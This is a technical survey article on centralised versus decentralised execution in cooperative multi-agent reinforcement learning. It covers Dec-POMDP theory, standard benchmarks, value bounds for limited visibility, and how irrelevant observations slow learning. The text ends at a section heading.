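# Centralised and Decentralised Execution in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: When Extra Observations Help and When They Harm

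## Who sees what, and who decides, when a team acts

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents, such as robots, simulated vehicles or units in a computer game, learn by trial and error to earn one shared reward. The designers must decide what each agent may know during execution, when the agents act after training. Under decentralised execution, each agent chooses its action using only its own observations and memory. Under centralised execution, the choice can draw on what the whole team observes.

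In a small example from *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016), simulated cars cross a four-way junction on a 14×14 grid, with at most ten cars on it at once. Each car follows a fixed route, sees only the 3×3 block of cells around it, and at each step either advances one cell or brakes. The team loses 10 points when two cars land on the same cell, and a small penalty that grows with each car's time on the road discourages endless waiting. A run lasts 40 steps and counts as a failure if any cars collide.

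Sukhbaatar and colleagues compared a controller that each car applied to its own view with a single network that took in every car's view and chose every car's action. With feedforward networks, the separate cars failed in 20.6% of runs and the single network in 12.5%. With recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step, the separate cars failed in 19.5% of runs and the single network in 34.8%. The single recurrent network's failure rate had a standard deviation of almost 20 points over five training runs, so that comparison is weak evidence. The result is still strange, because the single network received everything the separate cars received and more, and could in principle have driven exactly as they did.

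Part of the explanation may be that a car seldom needs the extra information. *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2020) trained cars on a version of the same task to decide when to ask the others for messages. The cars communicated often while approaching and crossing a junction and much less afterwards, when the best action is to keep driving. After the junction, the position of a car on the far side of the grid is an irrelevant observation because it does not change which action is best, given what the agent already knows. A local control task is one in which the best action depends only on what is nearby in almost every situation.

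Which arrangement works better, especially in local control tasks, can depend on whether we compare the best return (total reward over an episode) that any policy could attain with the given information or the return that a policy reaches after training. Extra inputs can lower the return after training, but in a team with one shared reward they cannot lower the best attainable return.

### The Dec-POMDP

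Most research on the question uses one mathematical model, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, builds it from these parts:

- I, a set of n agents;
- S, the states of the environment, with a probability distribution over starting states;
- Aᵢ, the actions open to agent i (one action from each agent makes a joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ));
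- T(s, a, s′), the probability that joint action a turns state s into state s′;
- R(s, a), a single reward for the whole team;
- Ωᵢ, the observations that agent i can receive;
- O, the probability of each combination of observations, given the joint action and the new state;
- H, the horizon, or number of steps, and γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Most work uses one or the other.

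At the junction, a state is the position and route of every car, and Ωᵢ is the set of observations car i can get from its 3×3 block. All agents act at once, then each gets its own observation oᵢ and the team gets its reward. One observation rarely reveals the whole state, so an agent does better if it remembers its past actions and observations, which form its local history hᵢ. A policy maps this history to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The team looks for the set of policies with the highest expected return, E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)]. Many published methods use only the latest observation. Amato warns that these "reactive" policies can in general be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history, though they do fine where little is hidden or where the past doesn't help.

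The problem is much harder to solve exactly when agents have separate views. If every agent sees the full state, the time needed grows polynomially with the size of the problem. With a single controller that has a partial view, the problem is in PSPACE, which means essentially exponential time. With separate partial views, the problem is a Dec-POMDP, which is NEXP-complete, or essentially doubly exponential in Amato's description. These are worst-case results for finite problems with a fixed horizon, and hardly anyone tries to solve a realistic task exactly.

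### One controller or several, full view or local view

Zhao, Rantala and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Local Observations for Robust Robot Learning*, set out three ways to control the same system. In terms of histories they look like this:

| Arrangement | What each policy maps to what | What is in view | How actions come about |
|---|---|---|---|
| One controller | (h₁, …, hₙ) → (a₁, …, aₙ) | Everything the team observes | Jointly |
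| Separate policies, full view | (h₁, …, hₙ) → aᵢ | Everything the team observes | Each agent picks its own |
| Separate policies, local view | hᵢ → aᵢ | The agent's own history | Each agent picks its own |

The word "centralised" conflates what a policy observes with whether one decision-maker picks all the actions. Amato points out that two standard models, the multi-agent MDP, where everyone sees the state, and the multi-agent POMDP, where everyone shares observations, do not specify whether control is central. He proposes separate names for centralised and decentralised control, but the names have not caught on.

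When all agents see the same things, choosing actions jointly adds nothing at the optimum. A fully informed controller has an optimal deterministic plan, which is a table from joint histories to joint actions. If every agent has a copy and carries out its own part of each joint action, the team behaves exactly as the controller would. However, all the agents need the same table. If two cars reach a crossing together, "north first" and "east first" may be equally good, and cars that learned separately might settle on different conventions.

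Choosing actions jointly can also matter during training, while policies are still random. A single controller can randomly choose which agent goes first, whereas two separate policies that randomise independently will sometimes both go at once.

Zhao and colleagues take the comparison one step further, to the learning itself. Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that makes an action more likely when it turned out better than expected; the advantage A measures by how much. Suppose the single controller draws each agent's action independently given the state s, so that π(a | s) = ∏ᵢ πᵢ(aᵢ | s). The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and therefore

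∇J = E[∇ log π(a | s) · A(s, a)] = Σᵢ E[∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | s) · A(s, a)].

The right-hand side is the sum of the gradients that separate agents would follow if they all saw the state, shared the reward and estimated the advantage in the same way. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the fundamental difference between single-agent and multi-agent learning is what the policies observe. This conclusion depends heavily on the proof's assumptions. The agents draw their actions independently, which rules out the single coin at the crossing, and each agent's policy has its own parameters, whereas a real single controller usually passes all its inputs through shared layers. Still, the result makes observation the sensible thing to study first, and most of the evidence is about observation.

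An agent's communication scope is the set of agents whose information reaches it when it acts. This set can be empty, or it can include the nearest few agents, those within some radius, or all of them. When it includes all of them, communication becomes equivalent to centralised observation. Amato notes that if messages are instant, noiseless and carry no penalty, agents lose nothing by sending everyone their observations at every step, and the Dec-POMDP becomes a multi-agent POMDP.

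Real messages take time to arrive and can be lost. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) gives limits on communication as a common reason for decentralised execution. In *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* (2023), cars on a limited channel crashed more often and lost more messages in transit when the message size was 128 than when it was 32. An agent that relies on a teammate's data also struggles when the teammate fails, as Zhao and colleagues found when they disabled a mobile robot's arm.

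### Centralised training and the algorithms

Training usually happens in a simulator, which can expose everything. In centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), the learning algorithm uses all the agents' histories and often the true state, while each learned policy uses only its own agent's history. Amato traces the idea back to work on team decisions in the 1950s and says that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined CTDE. His view of it covers anything that agents use in learning but lack when acting, even shared network weights.

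An algorithm that a paper lists as "centralised" is often centralised only in training, and its agents see no more when they act than independent learners do. If such an algorithm wins on a benchmark, we learn little about centralised execution.

Independent Q-learning (IQL) is about the simplest method. Each agent learns its own function Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ), which estimates the return from taking action aᵢ after history hᵢ, and treats its teammates as part of the environment. Independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO) gives each agent an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates expected return during training. Both the actor and the critic use local information. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move the policy. The usual IPPO code trains one network shared by all agents, so strictly speaking it belongs under centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE).

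Value decomposition networks (VDN) approximate the team's value by a sum of the agents' separate estimates, Q(h, a) ≈ Σᵢ Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ), and fit the sum to the shared reward. Each agent then picks the action with the highest value under its own Qᵢ. QMIX replaces the sum with a mixer, a small network whose weights depend on the full state. *FACMAC* (Peng, Rashid and colleagues, 2020) gives the constraint on the mixer as ∂Q/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent. Raising any one agent's value can then never lower the team's, so the actions that maximise each Qᵢ separately also maximise Q, and the agents can act without the mixer. Because of this constraint, QMIX cannot represent a task in which one agent's best action depends on what another does at the same moment.

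Multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO) is IPPO with a critic that sees joint information. The actors still use only local histories.

The Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT) uses centralised execution, although many papers classify it as CTDE. Its encoder reads all the agents' current observations. Its decoder produces actions one agent at a time, each conditioned on the observations and on the actions already chosen. This keeps joint choice tractable. Four robots with four actions each have 4⁴ = 256 joint actions, but choosing in sequence requires considering only 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 options. A variant, MAT-Dec, replaces the decoder with separate policies that each see their own observation. A performance gap between MAT and MAT-Dec therefore combines the effects of seeing more and choosing jointly.

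### The benchmarks and what an agent sees in them

The same few test environments recur throughout this literature, and they differ a good deal in how much an agent sees by default.

The particle environments put agents on a two-dimensional plane. In Simple Spread, three agents have to cover three landmarks without bumping into each other. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) reports that each agent receives its own position and velocity and the relative positions of all the other agents and landmarks. It classes the task as fully observable, which is nearly right, but agents do not observe each other's velocities. In Speaker-Listener, a speaker that cannot move sees only the colour of the goal landmark, and a listener that can move sees three landmarks but not which one is the goal. The team succeeds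 only if the speaker learns to signal the goal to the listener.

In Level-Based Foraging (LBF), agents and food items on a grid have levels, and agents can pick up an item only if the combined level of those loading it is at least the item's level. By default every agent sees the position and level of everything on the grid, but variants with "-2s" in their names limit the view to two cells. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) describes the sparse rewards as the main difficulty, since agents must reach the same item together before they earn anything.

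In the Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE), robots fetch requested shelves, deliver them to a workstation and put them back. The team earns a reward only for a complete delivery. Each robot sees the 3×3 square around it. Papoudakis and colleagues describe this observation as 71 numbers, with eight about the robot itself and seven for each of the nine cells. One of the seven indicates whether the cell holds a requested shelf, so a robot can tell that a shelf is requested only when the shelf is inside its square.

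In Sukhbaatar and colleagues' Traffic Junction task, each car sees a 3×3 block and can message all other cars. Later work such as *TarMAC* (2018) kept this arrangement. Harder versions have more lanes and several connected junctions.

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) consists of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, with 14 scenarios according to *SMACv2* (2022), which introduced its successor. Each agent controls one unit and observes the distance, relative position, health, shield and type of units within a sight range of 9, along with the last actions of allies in that range. Its shooting range is only 6, so it can see every enemy it could hit at a given step. An ally beyond the sight range looks the same as a dead one. The full state, which includes every unit on the map, is available only during training.

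Multi-Agent MuJoCo, which Peng and colleagues introduced, divides the joints of one simulated robot body among several agents. A parameter k sets how many joints away from its own an agent can see. Peng and colleagues used k = 0 in their experiments, so each agent saw its own part of the body, but the Farama Foundation's *MaMuJoCo (Multi-Agent MuJoCo)* documentation gives a default of 1 for the maintained version. Two papers that both report "default" results on this benchmark may therefore have given their agents different views. The software also has a setting for full observation, but it assigns all the joints to a single agent, so turning it on changes both who sees and who decides.

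| Default scope | Benchmark | What an agent perceives | How experimenters can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents | Simple Spread | Relative positions of all agents and landmarks | Zhao and colleagues limit it to the k nearest agents |
| All agents | LBF | Position and level of every agent and food item | "-2s" tasks: two cells |
| One agent, one way | Speaker-Listener | Speaker: goal colour. Listener: landmarks and the speaker's message | Add the goal to the listener's input |
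| Within a radius | SMAC | Units within distance 9 | Shorter or longer sight range |
| Within a radius | RWARE | 3×3 cells | Larger square |
| Within a radius | Traffic Junction | 3×3 cells | Messages from nearby cars or from all |
| None, or the nearest joints | Multi-Agent MuJoCo | Own joints, plus those up to k away | Larger k, up to the whole body |

Even the combined observations of all agents can leave out part of the environment. *Dynamic Sight Range Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that LBF and RWARE by default build the global state by combining the agents' observations. In LBF with full view, this leaves nothing out because each observation already covers the grid. In RWARE, the smallest warehouse holds 48 shelves, but four robots with 3×3 views cover at most 36 cells between them, so a controller with their centralised observation cannot see every shelf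 and may well miss a requested one.

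## Theory: what extra observations can add to the best attainable result

Extra observations cannot lower a team's best attainable expected return if each agent keeps all its original observations, because the agents can ignore the additions. If hᵢ is agent i's original history and hᵢ⁺ is its history with the additions, a function f that deletes the additions gives hᵢ = f(hᵢ⁺). For any old policy πᵢ, the new policy πᵢ⁺(hᵢ⁺) = πᵢ(f(hᵢ⁺)) picks the same actions with the same probabilities. A team using these new policies has the same distribution of states and rewards, so it can still reach every expected return it could reach before.

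A neural network can also ignore an input if its weights on that input are zero. Training may not find those weights, so learned policies can still get worse when they receive more observations.

The argument depends on three conditions. First, the new input must be added to the old one. If a designer instead replaces the positions of the two nearest teammates with the average position of the whole team, no function f recovers the old input, and the best attainable return may fall. Second, getting the information must not take actions or time, because an agent that uses an action to send a message, or waits for one, faces a different task. Third, the agents must share one reward. When their interests differ, extra information can make everyone worse off. For example, two traders who would have insured each other against tomorrow's coin toss can't do so once one of them knows the result.

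### From the full state down to local views

Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, put the main arrangements in order. Let Q(h, a) be the best expected return from joint history h onwards if the team takes joint action a now. They prove that

Q\* ≤ Q_BG ≤ Q_POMDP ≤ Q_MDP.

Q\* is the value for a Dec-POMDP. Q_POMDP is the value for a team that shares all its observations at once, and Q_MDP is the value for a team that will see the true state from the next step on. In Q_BG the agents learn what their teammates saw, but one step late. (BG stands for Bayesian game, a game whose players hold private information.)

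The proof varies k, the number of steps by which teammates' observations are delayed. With k = 0, the team shares all observations immediately, and k = 1 gives Q_BG. When k equals the horizon, no teammate's observation arrives in time to be useful, so the problem is an ordinary Dec-POMDP. A team with a delay of k steps can copy a team with a delay of k + 1 by waiting one more step before using teammates' observations, so a longer delay can never raise the optimum. The last inequality holds because the true state is at least as informative about the future as any collection of observations.

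The decentralised tiger problem, an old test case that Oliehoek and colleagues use, shows how large the gaps can be. Two agents face two doors, with a tiger behind one and a treasure behind the other. At each step, each agent opens one of the doors or listens. When both listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85, and neither knows what the other heard. Opening a door puts the tiger behind a random door again. In the standard version, the team gets 20 if both agents open the treasure door, −50 if both open the tiger's door, −100 if they open different doors and −2 if both listen. If one opens a door while the other listens, the team gets 9 for the treasure and −101 for the tiger.

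| What an agent knows when it acts | Best expected return over three steps |
|---|---|
| Its own sounds | 5.19 |
| Its own sounds, and its teammate's one step late | 8.8 |
| Both agents' sounds, at once | 13.0 |
| Where the tiger is | 60 |

Oliehoek and colleagues report the 5.19, and the other three values come from working backwards from the last step with the same rewards. When agents do not share their sounds, the best plan is for each to listen twice and then open a door only if its own two sounds agreed. Two matching sounds are right 97% of the time, but the teammate may have heard two that point to the other door. The agents therefore open different doors in about 3% of cases, which alone lowers the expected return by 3.25. Agents that share their sounds always agree on the door, so they avoid this loss.

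Oliehoek and colleagues used the higher values as optimistic estimates in a search for the best plan. Such a search can discard a partial plan once its estimate falls below the value of a complete plan already found. On the four-step tiger problem, the search with Q_MDP, the full-state value, examined 37.5 billion partial plans and took five days, because its estimates were too optimistic to rule out many of them. The search with Q_BG examined 301 million and took less than an hour. Q_MDP also led a quick one-pass planner to a plan worth 3.19, when the optimum is 4.80, because it overrates opening a door at the third step.

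### Fewer plans, harder search

Sharing more information also makes the optimum easier to compute. The problem can be solved in polynomial time when agents have a full view, but it is NEXP-complete when their views are separate. Oliehoek and colleagues note that the infinite-horizon Dec-POMDP is undecidable.

In the three-step tiger problem, an agent can have 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different histories of sounds and has three actions for each, which makes 3⁷ = 2,187 plans per agent and about 4.8 million for the pair. A controller that hears what both agents hear has 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 joint histories and nine joint actions for each, which makes 9²¹, or about 10²⁰ plans. These include every pair of separate plans.

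Yet the controller's problem is easier, because it can treat each joint history separately, working backwards from the last step. Agents with separate views can't do this because they have no common estimate of the state to plan from. Whether the left door is a good choice after two sounds on the right depends on what the teammate will do after each thing it might have heard. Oliehoek and colleagues show that the best continuation in a Dec-POMDP depends on both the team's past and future policies, so an exact method seems to need to consider every possible past policy. The number of joint plans also grows very fast with the number of steps. Amato's formula gives about 2 × 10¹⁴ for a four-step tiger problem and about 4 × 10²⁹ for five steps.

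With full observation, the solution time is polynomial in the size of the problem written out over joint actions. Ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, joint actions in every state, and the number of states also grows exponentially with the number of agents. The result is therefore useful for small teams, such as two robots, but of little use for a team of fifty.

### The shelf a teammate is heading for

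How much a wider view adds depends on the task. *Centralized Permutation Equivariant Policy for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Bollig and colleagues, 2025) gives a warehouse example in which robot A has to choose between two requested shelves. The right choice depends on where robot B is, so if A sees the shelves but not B, it can't tell which one to fetch.

Suppose a robot and its teammate each go to either a left or a right shelf. The robot gets a reward of 1 if it takes the shelf its teammate is not heading for and 0 otherwise, and the teammate goes left or right with probability 1/2. If the robot can't see its teammate and goes left with probability p, its expected reward is p · ½ + (1 − p) · ½ = 0.5, whatever p is. If it can see its teammate, it can always pick the other shelf and get 1. If the reward instead depends only on the robot's own choice, say 1 for the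 left shelf and 0 for the right, the robot can get 1 whether or not it sees its teammate, so the teammate's position is an irrelevant observation.

In general, let x be the extra information and r(a, x) the expected reward for action a when x is the case. For a single decision, the value of seeing x is

E[max over a of r(a, x)] − max over a of E[r(a, x)].

The gain from the extra observation is never negative, and it is zero exactly when one action is best for every x that can occur. Real tasks often mix situations where the gain is zero with situations where it is positive. If the robots compete for a shelf in only a tenth of all trips, seeing the teammate adds 0.05 per trip on average, and an experimenter who compares a few noisy training runs could easily miss that.

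The example also depends on the teammate acting randomly. If the designer chooses both policies, one robot can always go left and the other always right, and the team earns the full reward without either robot observing the other. Information about a teammate helps only with behaviour that the team can't settle in advance, such as its response to a request that only it can see. A convention helps little in the tiger problem because no fixed agreement reveals where the tiger is.

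### One learner or several with the same view

The results so far concern the best policies that exist. Zhao and colleagues instead consider one step of learning, and show that a single controller and separate learners have equivalent policy gradients under four assumptions. Each assumption matters, though violating some is worse than violating others.

Zhao and colleagues assume that all agents see the full state. Suppose instead that agent i sees only oᵢ, while the advantage A is still computed from the state. The same derivation holds with πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ) in place of πᵢ(aᵢ | s). The sum of the agents' gradients is then the correct gradient for a team restricted to local views, but it no longer matches the gradient for a controller that sees s. The controller's best attainable return is at least as high as the team's.

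They also assume that the controller draws each agent's action independently. Suppose two cars meet at a crossing and the team earns 1 if exactly one car goes. If the cars go with probabilities p and q, the expected reward is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). At p = q = ½ this equals ½ and both of its derivatives, 1 − 2q and 1 − 2p, are zero. Gradient ascent therefore leaves both cars' probabilities unchanged, and a controller with a factorised policy is stuck at the same point, as the proposition predicts. A controller with a separate probability for each of the four joint actions is not stuck, because its gradient raises the probabilities of the two joint actions in which one car goes and lowers the other two. Sampling noise eventually moves real learners away from this point, so the harm is mostly a delay in learning. The Multi-Agent Transformer's decoder deliberately drops the independence assumption.

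Each separate policy must also have the same distributional form as the matching part of the controller, either a Gaussian with diagonal covariance for continuous actions or a categorical distribution for discrete ones. If the controller's Gaussian has off-diagonal terms, it can explore with correlated movements of two robot joints, which separate policies cannot do. Shared layers in the controller also break the match, because an update that improves one agent's action changes the other agents' actions too.

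Finally, all agents must have the same reward and the same advantage estimates. With individual rewards, each agent maximises its own return, so a robot may take a shelf that a teammate could have fetched more easily. Separate critics do less damage when the reward is shared, but the agents' advantage estimates still differ. The usual estimate, r + γV(s′) − V(s), inherits the errors of the critic V, and critics trained separately make different errors. IPPO, which uses local critics, departs further from the assumption. Zhao and colleagues justify the equal advantages in their proof by writing the team's reward as a function of one agent's action, r(s, a) = r(s, aᵢ). This is false for most team tasks, including the crossing, but the proof only requires every agent to use the same advantage estimate.

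Even when all four assumptions hold, the equality is between plain policy gradients, and most experiments use PPO. PPO's clipping rule typically limits the change in an action's probability to a factor of about 1.2. A single controller applies this limit to the probability of the joint action, while separate learners each apply it to the probability of their own action. If each of eight agents raises the probability of its action by a factor of 1.1, all of them stay within their limits, but the probability of the joint action rises by a factor of 1.1⁸, or about 2.1, which exceeds the single controller's limit. The two setups would then learn at different speeds from the same data and the same observations.

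### Local views that lose nothing

The shelf example with an individual reward is a task in which a local view is as good as a full one. Zhao and colleagues borrow a general condition for this from work on partially observed control, the information state. It is a compressed version z = σ(h) of the history h with two properties:

- it predicts the reward as well as the full history does, E[R | h, a] = E[R | z, a];
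- it predicts its own next value as well as the full history does, P(z′ | h, a) = P(z′ | z, a).

An agent that keeps only z can still act optimally. If h is everything the team has seen and z is what one agent has seen, we can check the two properties to find out whether the agent needs its teammates' information.

An observation can easily pass one half of this test and fail the other. For example, a robot that earns its reward by keeping its battery charged can predict its current reward from the battery meter alone. But if a teammate may be occupying the only charger, the robot can't predict the next meter reading from the meter alone, so the second property fails and the teammate's position is worth knowing.

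In a team, the shared reward includes what the other agents earn, which no agent can predict from its own surroundings, so the first property, read literally, almost never holds. The condition becomes useful if the reward is a sum of local rewards and each agent affects only its own part. Zhao and colleagues argue that many multi-agent tasks are weakly coupled in roughly this way and that local observations "may be sufficient", but they offer this as an intuition and don't prove it for any benchmark.

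The test is also stricter than necessary. Suppose the team gets a bonus whenever it rains on the far side of the map. An agent that can't see the rain can't predict the reward, but it doesn't need to, because the rain doesn't affect which actions are best.

### How fast distant agents stop mattering

In many tasks, distant agents have a small effect. Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, work out how small it is when the agents are nodes of a fixed graph. An agent's next state depends on its own action and on the current states of its neighbours, its reward rᵢ depends on its own state and action, and the team's reward is the average of the rᵢ. Each agent chooses its action from its own state alone. Their intended applications include traffic signals that release cars into the next road, and epidemics in which a node's risk depends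 on how many of its neighbours are infected.

Fix everyone's policies, and let Qᵢ(s, a) be the discounted reward that agent i itself can expect after state s and joint action a. Take a second state and joint action, (s′, a′), that agree with the first for every agent within κ hops of i and may differ in any way beyond that. The exponential decay property holds with constants c and ρ if

|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s′, a′)| ≤ c ρ^(κ+1).

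Qu and colleagues show that every task of this kind has the property with ρ = γ and c = r̄/(1 − γ), where r̄ is the largest local reward. This holds because influence travels one hop per step. A difference κ + 1 hops away cannot reach agent i before step κ + 1, so agent i's rewards have the same distribution in both cases up to step κ. After that, the rewards can differ by at most r̄ per step, so the discounted difference totals at most r̄γ^(κ+1)/(1 − γ).

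With rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible value of Qᵢ is also 1/(1 − γ), so the bound is a fraction γ^(κ+1) of that maximum.

| Discount γ | Largest possible value | Bound at κ = 4 | Bound at κ = 10 | Bound at κ = 40 | Hops needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.001 | about 0 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.9 | 3.1 | 0.13 | 43 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 95 | 90 | 66 | 458 |

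At γ = 0.5 the bound is tight: an agent can ignore everyone more than four hops away and misjudge its value by at most about 3% of the maximum. At γ = 0.99, a very common setting in deep reinforcement learning, the bound is useless for any benchmark of ordinary size. Agents in a team of ten are at most nine hops apart, and even at κ = 8, which leaves out only agents at that distance, the bound is 91% of the maximum. The bound is also useless in a dense graph. If every agent is a neighbour of every other, one hop covers the whole team, and κ = 0 allows an error of γ times the maximum.

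The true influence can be much smaller than the bound. Qu and colleagues prove a tighter bound for systems in which the effect of the starting state fades quickly. Suppose that under every policy the distribution of agent i's state and action gets within c′μᵗ of its long-run distribution after t steps, for some μ below 1. Then the decay property holds with ρ = γμ and c = 2c′r̄/(1 − γμ). With γ = 0.99, μ = 0.5 and c′ = 1, the bound at ten hops drops from 90 to about 0.002. However, μ is hard to know, because the condition has to hold for every policy the agents might try, and people rarely measure it for a simulated robot or a video game.

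These results bound how much a value depends on distant agents under fixed policies, not how much a team loses by acting without seeing them. Qu and colleagues use κ in training. Each agent's critic takes in the states and actions of agents within κ hops, which keeps it small, while the actor sees only its own state. Their algorithm, Scalable Actor Critic, approaches a point where the gradient is almost zero, with an error that shrinks as ρ^(κ+1). Such a point need not be the best local policy (the two undecided cars at the crossing are at one), and the analysis doesn't compare it with what a team with a wider view could achieve. The decay property with ρ = γ holds for every task of this form, whether or not a wider view would help, so a designer can't use it alone to decide how far agents should see.

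*Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) extends the property to policies that also see their neighbours' states, and gives the same constants. These constants need some care, because an agent that reacts to its neighbours can respond to a distant change one step before the change reaches its own state. If its reward depends on its action, counting one hop fewer is safer.

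### Visibility limits when agents move

A fixed graph suits traffic lights better than robots, which move and meet different teammates at different times. In *Locally Interdependent Multi-Agent MDP*, DeWeese and Qu (2024) study a model in which the dependencies between agents change as they move. Its intended uses include obstacle avoidance and formation control. Their main result, which doesn't follow from the decay property, is that the gap in optimal value between a decentralised team with limited visibility and a fully informed team shrinks exponentially as the visibility radius grows. They also construct three explicit policies that come close to the optimum, so in this model a designer can write down a good local policy without searching for one.

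A radius V should work like a number of hops because distant agents need time to reach each other. Suppose agents move at most one unit per step and affect each other only within distance R. Two agents more than V apart can close the gap by at most two units per step, so they need more than (V − R)/2 steps to come within range. With R = 2 and V = 20, they can't affect each other before the tenth step, and at γ = 0.9 rewards from then on make up 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the total discounted weight. With V = 50 the share falls to 7%, but at γ = 0.99 it would still be 78%, so whether the guarantee is useful again depends on the discount factor.

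The geometry covers two agents on their own, but three in a row are harder to handle. Suppose A can see B, and B can see C, but A cannot see C. If B suddenly swerves to avoid C, A has no warning and may collide with B long before it could have met C. A guarantee for limited visibility therefore also has to deal with what agents know about their neighbours' neighbours.

An exponential rate describes what happens as the visibility radius grows, but a robot's sensors usually have a small fixed range. *Thinking Beyond Visibility* (2025) gives asymptotic results for varying visibility and separately studies how the policies perform when visibility is fixed. It also extends the model so that nearby agents can affect each other's movements as well as each other's rewards. The extended model covers collisions that block the way and formations that earn a reward only when every agent is in position.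 A small formation is a local interaction, but a single missing agent still brings the reward to zero, so every member needs to know about all the others.

### Influence that fades with distance, and influence that never arrives

In some systems, physical effects weaken the influence of distant agents, whatever the discount factor. *Signal attenuation enables scalable decentralized multi-agent reinforcement learning over networks* (Suttle, Sharma and Sadler, 2025) studies a network of radars that each choose a transmission power to detect a flying target. More power strengthens a radar's echo but also interferes with the other radars and makes the network easier to intercept. A radar's reward is its signal strength divided by noise plus interference, and the direct interference from another radar falls with the square of the distance. Each radar's policy observes only the radars within κ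 hops, and Suttle and colleagues bound the error from leaving the others out of the value and gradient estimates.

This decay is slower than exponential. Doubling the distance cuts the interference from one radar to a quarter, but on an evenly covered plane the number of radars in a ring grows in proportion to the ring's distance. The total neglected interference can therefore keep growing slowly with the size of the network if all the radars transmit at similar power. It helps that a radar's power doesn't change where the target or the radars go next, so each choice affects rewards only at the moment it is made.

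Suttle and colleagues rely heavily on the assumption that a change in one radar's policy has only a bounded effect on the rewards of radars more than κ hops away. This assumption is close to what one would like to prove. They suspect it holds in their setting but leave the proof to later work.

A designer can leave an agent out of agent i's value function Qᵢ without any approximation if that agent cannot influence i's rewards. Syed and Bai (2025), in *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show how to find such agents from the structure of a task. They draw three graphs: who affects whose next state, who observes whom, and who affects whose reward. They unroll these graphs over time into a network of states, actions and rewards, then trace back from agent i's rewards to every agent with a path to them. They call these agents the value dependency set of i and prove that,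 for any discount factor, Qᵢ depends on no agent outside this set.

To choose its action, agent i also has to consider the agents whose rewards it can affect and every agent those rewards depend on. As long as the other policies stay fixed, an agent outside this larger set can't change which action is best for i. For example, two groups of robots in separate halls can ignore each other without losing any reward if they share no equipment and the total reward is the sum of each group's reward. A designer who knows the couplings between agents can work out before training which agents can be ignored. Knowing the couplings is realistic for heating zones that share walls but less so for a video game.

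The set can be large even when each graph is sparse. In an example from Syed and Bai, agents with individual rewards stand in a line, and each affects itself and the agent just before it. If agents observe only themselves, an agent's value depends only on itself and the agents after it. If each agent also observes the agent just before it, its actions respond to what it sees, so influence runs in both directions, and over a long enough horizon every agent's value depends on the whole line. In such cases, Syed and Bai suggest tracing influence for only κ time steps, on the view that near rewards matter more than distant ones. When agents observe only themselves and have individual rewards, this cut-off gives the κ-hop neighbourhoods of Qu and colleagues.

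The line of agents also shows a drawback of extra observations that the proof of monotonicity does not cover. Observing one neighbour cannot lower the best attainable return, but once the agents act on what they see, a critic needs the state of the whole line to compute the exact value.

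## Theory: how irrelevant observations damage learning

A policy that ignores a useless input always exists, but an agent has to find it from a limited number of samples. Until it has enough data to tell that the input is useless, the agent may act on that input.

### A lookup table with seven useless bits

Suppose the best action depends on three yes/no facts about an agent's surroundings. The agent keeps a lookup table with a separate average reward for each action in each situation, and three facts make 2³ = 8 situations. If the designer adds seven yes/no facts about distant teammates that have no effect on the reward, the table grows to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 situations, and the agent has to learn about each one from scratch.

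The agent gets 10,000 samples, spread evenly over the situations and two actions. The true rewards of the two actions differ by Δ = 0.1, and each sample has noise with standard deviation σ = 1. With N samples and K situations, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 2σ√(K/N), so the agent picks the better action with probability

P = Φ((Δ/2σ) · √(N/K)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

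| | Three relevant bits | Seven irrelevant bits added |
|---|---|---|
| Situations | 8 | 1,024 |
| Samples per action in each situation | 625 | about 5 |
| Standard error of the difference | 0.057 | 0.64 |
| Chance of picking the better action | 96% | 56% |
| Samples needed for 96% | 10,000 | 1.28 million |

Although its table can represent the same policy as the smaller table, the agent with ten bits does little better than random guessing because each irrelevant bit doubles the data it needs.

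The damage depends on how close the two actions' rewards are. If they differed by 1 instead of 0.1, the agent with the large table would still choose correctly 94% of the time. Irrelevant observations therefore mostly harm choices between actions with similar rewards, and a benchmark in which the rewards differ widely may not show any harm.

A designer who knows which seven bits are useless can also restore the 96% with the same data by merging the rows that differ only in those bits. If the designer knows only that three of the ten bits matter, the learner must choose among 120 sets of three, which takes far less than 128 times the data.

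### The same harm in linear regression

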